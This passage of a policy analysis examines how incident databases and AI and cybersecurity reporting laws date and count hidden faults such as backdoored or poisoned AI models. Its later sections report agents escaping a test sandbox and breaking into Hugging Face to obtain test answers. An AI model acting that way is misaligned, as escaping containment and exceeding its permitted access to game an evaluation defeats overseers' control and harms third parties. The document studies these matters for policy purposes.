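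Whether editors record one incident or several often depends on what journalists and companies have published. Paeth and colleagues mention a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, that has its own record because enough had been written about it. Other Russian disinformation appears in the database only as long-running campaigns. Paeth and colleagues had a similar difficulty with car crashes, because reports sometimes group a dozen accidents without enough detail to tell them apart. If a developer announced only that its backdoored model had affected "a number of customers", editors would have one event to record, however many had occurred.

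Even the number of models can be uncertain. Developers often change a model while keeping its name, and Atherton and McGregor caution researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. If a developer fine-tunes a poisoned model every month and the backdoor survives, the versions from one year could count as one model or twelve. This choice also determines whether a theft in June is a variant of a theft in January or a new incident.

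Published incident totals depend heavily on the counting method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 and 233 for 2024. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the database had for all of 2025. Human editors review each submission to the database, while the monitor collects news stories automatically in many languages. The monitor's broader coverage explains much of the gap, but duplication probably adds to it, since the monitor had at least three entries on the German wiki.

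### How the dating rule changes a trend

The choice of date can create a trend where none exists. Suppose attackers insert 200 backdoors a year for three years. Auditors find 20% of the hidden backdoors in each of the first two years, and 50% in the third, when they get a better scanner. A backdoor's age doesn't affect its chance of being found. A quarter of the backdoors activate in the year they are inserted, and the rest never do. Once investigators know about a backdoor, they can date any activation.

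| Year | Backdoors inserted | By insertion, as first published | By insertion, after Year 3 | By discovery | By activation, after Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 136 | 40 | 34 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 120 | 72 | 30 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 244 | 25 |

Attackers did the same thing every year, but none of the registers shows a flat line after Year 3.

If the register dates cases by insertion, the total for Year 1 is 40 at first, 72 a year later and 136 after Year 3. The most recent year always has the most discoveries still to come, so in the latest figures attacks appear to fall from 136 to 100. The totals as first published rise from 40 to 100 instead. Real databases also revise past years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart of the AI Incident Database's totals, carries a warning that the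 numbers for past years continue to change.

Dating by discovery is convenient for annual reports because it avoids these revisions: each newly found backdoor counts toward the year in which it is found. But the total rises in Year 2, even though the scanner is no better, because auditors are also finding backdoors left over from Year 1. It more than triples in Year 3 because the auditors have a better scanner. On this measure, a company that audits its models thoroughly will look worse than one that never checks.

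Dating by activation leaves out 267 of the 356 backdoors that auditors found. That is reasonable for measuring what happened to users, but poor for measuring how often attackers succeed in tampering with models. As with dating by insertion, the counts also have to be revised later, because investigators learn of most activations late. Here the yearly count falls from 34 to 25, although 50 backdoors activated every year.

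Statisticians can correct for late discoveries by dividing each year's total by the share of cases that auditors have normally found by that point. After Year 2, auditors have found 72 backdoors from Year 1, which is 36% of them, and 40 from Year 2, which is 20%. Dividing 72 by 0.36 and 40 by 0.20 gives the correct total of 200 for each year. After Year 3, the same method gives about 279, 333 and 500 for Years 1, 2 and 3. These estimates show a surge even though the rate of attack was steady, because the method is still based on auditors finding only 20% a year. Statisticians could fix this only if they knew how many backdoors the new scanner misses, which nobody knows outside an experiment.

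A register can avoid the worst of this by publishing the years of insertion and discovery for each case. Readers could then see that, of the 244 backdoors discovered in Year 3, 64 were from Year 1 and 80 were from Year 2. It also helps to give the date the figures were extracted. Atherton and McGregor recommend this for research on the companies and systems named in the database, because editors sometimes merge duplicate entries, which changes the totals even when nothing new has happened.

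### What dwell time measures

Security companies have measured hidden compromises for much longer than AI databases have. Their usual statistic is dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a network before someone detects the intrusion. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, the median was 14 days in the cases the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working in companies' IT jobs.

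Dwell time runs until discovery even if the backdoor activates first, so it can be much longer than the latent period, as it was at SolarWinds.

The median can rise without defenders becoming slower. Mandiant thinks the increase probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases, which tend to last longer. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it tracked in 2025, up from 8%. If a company investigates more long cases and fewer short ones, its overall median can rise even if the median for each type stays the same. In *M-Trends 2026*, the company's launch announcement, Kutscher (2026) suggests instead that attackers have become better at evading defences. Both explanations could be true, and the median alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

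In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the victims learned of the attack from the attacker. The figure was 44% in ransomware cases, because criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves. Attackers don't announce a dormant backdoor, so 14 days is a poor guess for how long one would stay hidden in a poisoned model. The 122-day figure is probably closer, but it still comes from attackers who are active inside a network and leave traces there.

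These figures leave out undetected intrusions, because an intrusion has no dwell time until somebody detects it. Even then, it enters Mandiant's statistics only if Mandiant investigates. Suppose that for every four intrusions detected, one stays hidden for longer than any of them. The median dwell time for all intrusions would then be longer than 62.5% of the detected cases, instead of 50%. If more than half of all intrusions were never detected, the true median could not be expressed as a number of days.

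The record of how an intrusion began can also be missing. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days. Mandiant notes that organisations that keep logs for the standard 90 days can't identify how the attackers got in. In an average case, they have lost about the first 300 days of evidence. Dating such an intrusion from the oldest surviving trace would greatly understate its length.

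The insertion could be easier to date in a poisoned model. Once investigators have traced the backdoor to a dataset, the developer's records should show when it collected the data and trained on it, even if the logs from real use no longer exist. Insertion may then be the best-documented date and first activation the worst-documented, which is a problem for databases that give priority to the date of harm.

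### When a recorded hazard does harm

An auditor's report of a backdoor may already be in a database as a hazard record when the backdoor first harms someone. An editor could then convert that record into an incident record, or keep it and link a new incident record to it.

Conversion is easy in the OECD's framework because Perset and colleagues use one severity field, with values from "hazard" to "disaster", and an editor would only have to change the value. The whole history would stay in one place, and nobody would count the backdoor twice.

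McGregor and colleagues preferred a new record. They planned to add the Israeli checkpoint reports to a new incident once a misidentification became known. The early warnings would become evidence for that incident, each with its own publication date. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a backdoor's activation alone wouldn't always justify creating a new incident.

The strongest reason to keep the hazard record is that the hazard usually continues. If the payload harms a customer of one company in the earlier example, the other 249 companies may still be running backdoored models. If the editor converted the record to an incident, people searching for open hazards would no longer find it. Software security avoids this problem by cataloguing a flaw separately from the attacks that exploit it. Mandiant makes a similar separation in its figures, counting an earlier compromise as the cause of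 the new intrusion in 30% of its ransomware cases.

Separate records also let readers calculate how often known backdoors later cause harm. Suppose a database holds 50 hazard records and five of those backdoors later harm someone. If the database links each new incident record to the original hazard record, readers can see that 10% of the known backdoors caused harm. If it converts the hazard records into incident records instead, it shows 45 hazards and five incidents, and without an edit history nobody can tell whether those five began as warnings. The date of the warning also matters to victims, because a company that had known about the backdoor for six months has more to explain than one that had not known.

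Linked records seem the better default, despite a small drawback. Anyone who adds the hazards to the incidents will count some backdoors twice, so a database has to publish the two totals separately.

Linking separate hazard and incident records also works when the harm is discovered before the backdoor. Suppose editors have dated an incident to a theft in December, and the following April investigators trace the theft to a backdoor in a model trained in September. The editors can keep the December date, create a hazard record dated September and link the two. Any later theft through the same backdoor can have its own date and a link to the same hazard record.

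## What starts the reporting clock in AI and cybersecurity rules

A company with a duty to report has only days to do so, whereas a database editor can correct a date years later. Every reporting rule has to specify what creates the duty, which in AI law is usually a harm, and what starts the clock, which is usually something the company learns. Under most AI rules, a developer that finds a dormant backdoor has no duty to report it if it has hurt nobody, so the clock doesn't start.

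### California's clause on altered weights

Of three closely related state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force in December 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident in four parts, one of which comes close to describing a backdoor. It covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if the act "results in death or bodily injury". An attacker who secretly rewrites a model's weights has therefore not caused a critical safety incident under this clause until someone is injured or killed. Financial loss isn't enough, however large. Legislators narrowed the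 law deliberately, and a bill analysis from the California Legislature lists, among the amendments, limiting certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The clause's wording also leaves open whether poisoning counts as an unauthorised modification. It plainly covers an attack like Lazarus, in which the attacker edits the stored weights directly. But if the attacker only plants text on the web, the developer's own training run changes the weights, and the developer authorised that run. An injured user could still argue that the developer never authorised the change the poison caused.

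Another part of the definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk". The model must have contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The harm has to arise from a single incident, so the question of what counts as one incident, which database editors also face, has legal consequences. Suppose a backdoored agent steals $20 million from each of 60 companies. The $1.2 billion total passes the threshold only if the thefts count as one incident.

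The law also covers loss of control of a model, a term it doesn't define, if this causes death or bodily injury.

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A dormant backdoor doesn't meet this test because the model isn't yet using any technique. A payload that secretly switches off monitoring might meet it once the model produces it in real use. The clause also excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so an auditor who triggers the payload in a test has probably not created a reportable incident.

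Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it has 24 hours to report it to the police or another suitable authority. The shorter deadline applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Read literally, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report a newly found backdoor that will disable hospital equipment within days, unless the deception clause happens to apply. The developer would still have other strong reasons to call the authorities.

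A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the section reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack. It doesn't have to give the date of discovery, although the deadline depends on that date, so an official couldn't tell from the required items alone whether a report was on time. The law doesn't specify whether the date of an incident involving altered weights is the day of the alteration or the day of the injury. The day of the injury fits better, since the definition isn't met before then. A developer that learns more can amend its report but doesn't have to.

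Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Editors of public databases therefore can't count on these reports to correct the dates in their databases.

### Reasonable belief in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Both use California's definition of a critical safety incident but set a much shorter reporting deadline. Sidhu and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the New York law instead set the threshold at death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

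New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version lawmakers sent forward, starts the clock only when a developer learns such facts. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the same wording from the law as enacted. Both states keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

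"Reasonable belief" depends on what the developer has learned, even if it hasn't drawn the obvious conclusion. Suppose its engineers have a report of an injury, a log that shows the payload, and a trigger that reproduces it. The 72 hours would probably start even if senior managers still thought the injury was a coincidence. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when it finished investigating.

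New York's two starting events could conflict, because a company usually believes that an incident has occurred before it formally determines that one has. If the company could always count from the determination, the reasonable-belief wording would have almost no effect. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, which supports counting from the earlier event. A developer would be unwise to rely on the other reading, since the penalty is up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones.

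But the belief must be that a critical safety incident has occurred, and a backdoor alone isn't one. Most scanner alarms in routine scans are false, so an alarm would rarely be enough even for a reasonable belief that the model has a backdoor. It also doesn't show whether anyone has been injured.

New York reports must include the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. But the state's new oversight office can write rules about additional reporting, including information reported after an incident. It could use that power to require separate dates for insertion, activation and discovery without a new statute.

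The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the law's duties do not begin until 2028. The bill set later dates for safety frameworks and outside audits but none for incident reports, so the reporting duty probably takes effect when the law does.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

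The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models, and both depend on a "serious incident". A serious incident is one in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A backdoor that has led to none of these is not a serious incident.

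Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to national market surveillance authorities as soon as they establish that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The compliance guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* gives the outer limit as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues give shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

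The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, makes it hard to tell when Article 73 begins to matter. It postpones most of the Chapter III duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment or law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027. Rules for systems built into regulated products start in 2028.

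Article 73 is outside Chapter III, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 didn't change. The reporting duty may therefore already formally apply. But Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the postponement as covering the whole legal framework for these systems. Without that framework, the duty may apply to few systems before December 2027.

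Official guidance doesn't settle when a dormant backdoor starts the reporting clock. The European Commission published draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty, although the duty starts only when a serious incident has occurred.

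The reporting duty for general-purpose models matters most for a backdoored chatbot or coding agent. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Article doesn't specify a number of days. The Brussels Times reported during the German wiki affair that the Commission has had new powers to oversee these developers since August 2026.

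### The Code of Practice's four deadlines

The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into days. The Code is voluntary, so a developer that hasn't signed it still has the duty in Article 55 but not these particular deadlines. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Measure 9.3 requires an initial report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
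- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A developer must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait for a full technical explanation.

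The five-day rule may cover some backdoors that have never been activated. The Code counts the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, and its glossary defines exfiltration to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage. An attacker who edits stored weights, as in Lazarus, must first gain that access. The developer may then have five days to report the access after learning of it, even if the backdoor is dormant and nobody has been hurt. An attacker who poisons web pages doesn't need access to the stored weights, so an identical backdoor inserted that way would probably have no reporting deadline. This is odd, because the developer's customers face the same risk in both cases.

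The Code gives security breaches their own deadline, which suggests that developers must report a breach even if it causes none of the harms listed in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The separate deadline would have little purpose if it applied only to breaches that caused a harm that already had a deadline. A developer could still argue that a breach without those harms falls outside the duty, because the Code helps companies comply with the Act, whose definition doesn't mention security breaches.

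### What the AI Office learns, and when

The Code lists nine kinds of information about a serious incident, and the initial report must contain seven of them. One is the incident's start and end dates, "or best approximations thereof" if these are unclear, which suits backdoors better than a single date would. The initial report must also describe the chain of events that led to the incident. A developer that knows when the backdoor was inserted can include that date there, even if it dates the incident itself from the harm.

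The two remaining items can come later. One is the analysis of root causes, which includes the inputs that led to the harmful output. For a backdoor, those inputs contain the trigger, which other companies would need in order to search their own logs. The other covers patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A developer whose model first harmed someone the 400th time it produced the payload could therefore leave the earlier 399 activations out of its initial report.

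While an incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, adding the remaining information as it becomes available. The developer must then send a final report within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures for the harm, where possible, and for the wider risk. An incident may therefore count as resolved well before the danger ends, because people can still be running downloaded copies of the backdoored model.

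Developers may include similar incidents that occur within the reporting period in their reports on the first one, and the first incident's deadlines then apply. If a backdoor harms three customers in a week, one series of reports is enough, but this doesn't make the three events a single incident for other purposes. If a backdoor damages property and causes a death a few days later, the 15-day limit for the property damage could end after the ten-day limit that would apply to the death alone, so a careful developer would meet the earlier deadline.

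According to the Code's preamble, information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of it. Signatories therefore agree to track relevant information beforehand, and to keep the documentation they gather for at least five years. That documentation doesn't necessarily include every log of ordinary use.

### The first EU cases

In cases from 2026, the dispute is often about whether a duty to report exists at all. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on its agents' use of the German wiki. It sent no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) observes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

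In a third, more serious event in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the event was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such events as the first test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed. Without a rule for what counts as an incident, a developer that had found one backdoor and 25 activations could answer the first question with "none",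 "one" or "25".

### Four cybersecurity rules

General cybersecurity rules cover many more companies than the AI laws do, and some apply before anyone has suffered harm.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and other digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a more complete report within 72 hours (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

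A dormant backdoor may count as a severe incident under Article 14 of the Act, even though it isn't an actively exploited vulnerability. An incident is severe if it has introduced malicious code into a product or a user's systems, or could do so. The Amazon Q incident would probably have met this test if the rule had applied in 2025, because an attacker's code reached a released product, even though the code didn't work. A backdoor in a model's weights is a harder case, because weights are numbers and nobody would normally call them code. But if the payload downloads and runs an attacker's script, the backdoor could clearly put malicious code on a user's machine.

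The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health to report significant incidents, including those that could cause severe disruption or financial loss but haven't yet done so. The clock starts when the organisation becomes aware of such an incident. The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

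The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule in 2023 that starts the clock at a different event, when a listed company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make this decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, and then has four business days to disclose a material one. A backdoor in an AI company's main product could be material before it is ever activated, because customers might leave as soon as they heard of it.

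The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, requires an organisation to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A backdoor that could expose customer records but hasn't done so isn't yet a personal data breach.

These rules often bind the companies that use a model, whereas SB 53 binds only its developer. If a backdoored model leaks a hospital's patient records, the hospital may have deadlines under GDPR and NIS2. The model's developer may have a third deadline under the Code of Practice, which starts on the day the developer learns that its model was involved. That day could easily be weeks after the hospital finds out.

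### How much a company has to know

A company that discovers a backdoor gradually moves from suspicion to near certainty, and the rules start the clock at different points along the way. In their guidance, European data protection authorities consider an organisation "aware" under the GDPR once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly after a first warning before the clock starts. SB 53 does not define "discovering".

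A company has the most influence over its deadline under the SEC's rule because its own decision starts the clock, though it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It has less influence under the reasonable belief standard in New York and Illinois, because a regulator can examine the facts the company had and decide what they established.

A company may also know of a harm long before it connects it to its model. Suppose a patient dies in June after a device receives the wrong settings, and the developer hears about the death at once. In September, its engineers discover that a payload changed the settings. Under the Code of Practice, the developer must report within ten days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. If "involvement" means only that the hospital was using the model, the deadline passed in June. If it means that the model helped to cause the death, the clock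 started in September.

The later date is the better reading because Measure 9.3 is about involvement that led to the harm. The same reasoning applies to Article 73 and SB 53. Under both, the causal connection is part of what makes the event reportable, so a developer that knows only about the death hasn't yet discovered a reportable incident. But the clock might start in June if the developer already had enough information then to suspect its model, because an early suspicion based on good evidence can meet the Code's "reasonable likelihood" standard and the two states' "reasonable belief" standard.

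When the clock starts also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. In the wiki case, for example, some OpenAI employees said they had known for weeks. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois bill specifies whether the clock starts when an engineer, the security team or an executive knows. If an engineer's knowledge is enough, a research note about a suspicious payload could start the clock without the legal department knowing.

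The AI clocks generally start based on what a company knows, not what it should have known. The Code of Practice goes somewhat further, since signatories commit to checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for relevant information. This could matter because a company's own monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitoring, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a backdoor's payload is subtle, a customer's complaint may well be the developer's first evidence of it.

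### Whether a duty should wait for harm

The Hugging Face break-in prompted the most direct criticism of the state laws. OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to their test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

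Nobody died or was physically injured, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena think each of its conditions is debatable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish the task. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking skills, but apparently not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to establish is that the event demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the actual damage was limited. They conclude that the laws arguably required no report.

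Their main objection is that these conditions put the investigation before the report. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether catastrophic risk has risen, without the detailed information that reports are supposed to supply. Arnold and Llerena also argue that if developers have to report only mass deaths or enormous losses, the government will learn little that it wouldn't have learned from the news.

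That last argument applies less well to backdoors. A death caused by a hidden payload can look like an ordinary accident or a software error, so a report that identified the backdoor would give officials new information. But if reporting is required only after harm, it can't warn other users of the same model before they are harmed too.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what the government and the public could learn from an event. Reportable events would include those that are unexpected, indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, or demonstrate a failure of safety or security. A confirmed backdoor in a released frontier model would almost certainly qualify as a security failure, even if it had never been activated. They also want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even when they cause no harm.

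One argument for narrower duties is that they cost companies less. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature favours "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its risks, and wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The law encourages but does not require reports on non-frontier models. A narrow definition can also be easier to apply. A company facing a $3 million penalty can usually establish whether someone was injured, but people can disagree for months about whether a finding is "unexpected".

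Regulators' limited capacity is another reason. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about five to 15 companies, yet they still urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. If companies had to report every suspicious scan, officials would spend much of their time on false alarms. A report on a dormant backdoor could also put a working trigger in a government database, where a leak would let others use it.

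Arnold and Llerena address much of this. They would keep the narrow categories for heavier disclosures and use broader ones only for short reports, such as those required under the existing state laws. Events that need no emergency response could have longer deadlines, and a company still containing a problem could send a simple notice first and give the details later. They also propose strong confidentiality rules, and reports that combine or anonymise cases, so that developers aren't punished for finding problems.

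They consider voluntary disclosure a weak substitute because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI's public summary of the Hugging Face case left out much of what outside experts wanted to know, such as how secure the test environment was and how long it took to detect the break-in.

The two positions on backdoors are closer than they look. False alarms and regulators' workload are strong objections to a duty to report every suspicion, but much weaker objections to a duty to report a payload that auditors have confirmed in a released model. Few companies develop frontier models, and California's form requires only a date and a few short statements. A report could leak the backdoor's trigger, but the first notice could leave it out, as the Code of Practice already allows.

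### The rules side by side

The New York and Illinois rows describe the law from 1 January 2027. The NIS2, SEC and GDPR rows describe those rules as adopted.

| Rule | What must have happened | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident; for altered weights, this requires death or bodily injury | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
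| New York RAISE Act | The same | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that establish a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Learning facts that establish a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Establishing a causal link or its reasonable likelihood; awareness sets the outer limit | Immediately, and within 2, 10 or 15 days |
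| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Not specified | Without undue delay |
| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | A serious incident that the model caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Awareness | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a full notification |
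| NIS2 | A significant incident, including one that could cause severe disruption or loss | Awareness | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification |
| SEC rule | A material cybersecurity incident | The company's decision that the incident is material | Four business days |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness | 72 hours |

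## How nuclear safety and insurance law date faults that stayed hidden

Most AI laws require a report only after a hidden fault has hurt someone. US nuclear plant operators have had a stricter duty since 1984. They must report certain faults in safety equipment even if no emergency ever required that equipment. In insurance cases, courts have had to date harm that stayed hidden. Asbestos can take decades to make a worker ill, so courts had to decide which of many yearly policies should pay.

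### The 60-day report

The US federal regulation *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73) requires a nuclear plant's operator to send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a written report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. The requirement normally covers events that occurred up to three years before discovery.

Reportable events include any condition that "could have prevented" a system from performing its safety function, such as removing heat from the reactor. They also include most breaches of the plant's technical specifications, which limit how long safety equipment may be out of order while the reactor runs. Unlike most near-miss definitions for AI, the rule applies even when no accident was close.

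When the NRC revised its guidance on the rule, some commenters objected to reporting cases in which no function was lost. They pointed out that a system can be formally "inoperable" and still be capable of doing its job. The NRC kept the requirement because nobody can reasonably expect an inoperable system to work when needed. A similar argument holds that a dormant backdoor damages a model's integrity before it activates.

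Under the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (NUREG-1022, 2013), if a technician sees a problem and an engineer reviews it some days later, discovery occurs when the technician sees it, and the 60-day reporting period starts that day. California's and Illinois's AI laws do not specify whose knowledge counts.

An exception covers previously unrecognised conditions that need evaluation. The operator may evaluate such a condition first, at a pace that suits the danger, but must act once "significant doubts" arise about whether the equipment works. A suspicious score from a backdoor scanner would probably fall under this exception, while a confirmed payload would start the time limit immediately.

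### Dating a fault found in a test

Much safety equipment stands idle until someone tests it, so a test often reveals a fault of unknown age. If the test was on schedule, the guidelines tell operators to assume that the fault began when it was discovered, unless "firm evidence" shows that it is older. If the test was overdue, they should assume that the fault began when the test was due.

The assumption that a fault is new when it is found often decides whether the operator must report it, since a fault breaches the technical specifications only if it lasts longer than they allow. In one of the NRC's examples, a standby component may be out of order for seven days, after which the operator has eight hours to shut the reactor down. A monthly test shows that the component doesn't work, and a review finds that someone assembled it wrongly 30 days earlier. The operator must report the fault because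 the review provides firm evidence that it lasted too long. Without that evidence, the operator would treat the fault as new and, after a prompt repair, wouldn't have to report a breach of the specifications.

The NRC assumes that a fault began when a test found it. This is meant to keep routine test failures out of the reports, but it underestimates the fault's real age. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day between monthly tests, it will be about 15 days old on average when a test finds it, but the operator will record an age of zero.

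Another of the examples, an emergency generator panel that has lacked earthquake supports since the plant was built, is closer to a backdoor. A model's weights don't change by themselves either, so if an auditor finds a backdoor in April in a file identical to the one the developer released in October, the backdoor was there in October. Firm evidence would therefore nearly always be available for a released model, though it might be missing if the developer fine-tuned the model every month and kept no old versions.

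### Two faults at Browns Ferry

On 23 October 2010, with Unit 1 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shut down for refuelling, operators tried to cool the reactor with one of two water loops. Lights in the control room indicated that a valve was open, but after 110 seconds no water was flowing. The valve's disc had come off its stem and was stuck in the closed position. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012) attributes this to undersized threads on a part installed in about 1968. The Authority operates the plant.

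In an emergency, the same loop would have injected water into the reactor. The technical specifications allowed Unit 1 to run without the loop for seven days. TVA concluded that the disc had come loose before November 2008. The valve was last confirmed to have worked on 13 March 2009, 589 days before the discovery.

No emergency arose in that time. The NRC (2011) told the public that "no actual event occurred", but it rated the failure "red", the highest of four levels, because an unlikely series of events could have led to core damage. TVA had argued that the valve would still have opened in an emergency, and appealed the rating.

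TVA entered 23 October 2010 as the event date, explaining that the exact date on which the loop stopped meeting its requirements was hard to establish. Under the guidelines, operators should use the discovery date in such cases. The evidence proved that the fault had lasted longer than seven days, but it was too vague to give an exact start date. The NRC's letter on the appeal, *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011), gave a range instead, from 13 March 2009 to 23 October 2010.

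A fault at Unit 3 had a clearer beginning. TVA's *Licensee Event Report 50-296/2009-003-03* (2011) describes a backup cooling pump whose speed control lacked a piston and springs. TVA installed the control on 14 March 2006, and eight days later the reactor reached the pressure at which the pump had to be operable.

| | Unit 1 valve | Unit 3 pump control |
|---|---|---|
| Defective part installed | 1968–69 | 14 March 2006 |
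| Safety system out of order | Probably from 13 March 2009 | From 22 March 2006 |
| First sign noticed | 23 October 2010 | 13 February 2007 |
| TVA concludes that the system was inoperable | 23 October 2010 | 25 March 2010 |
| First report | 22 December 2010 | 24 May 2010 |
| Event date on the form | 23 October 2010 | 22 March 2006 |

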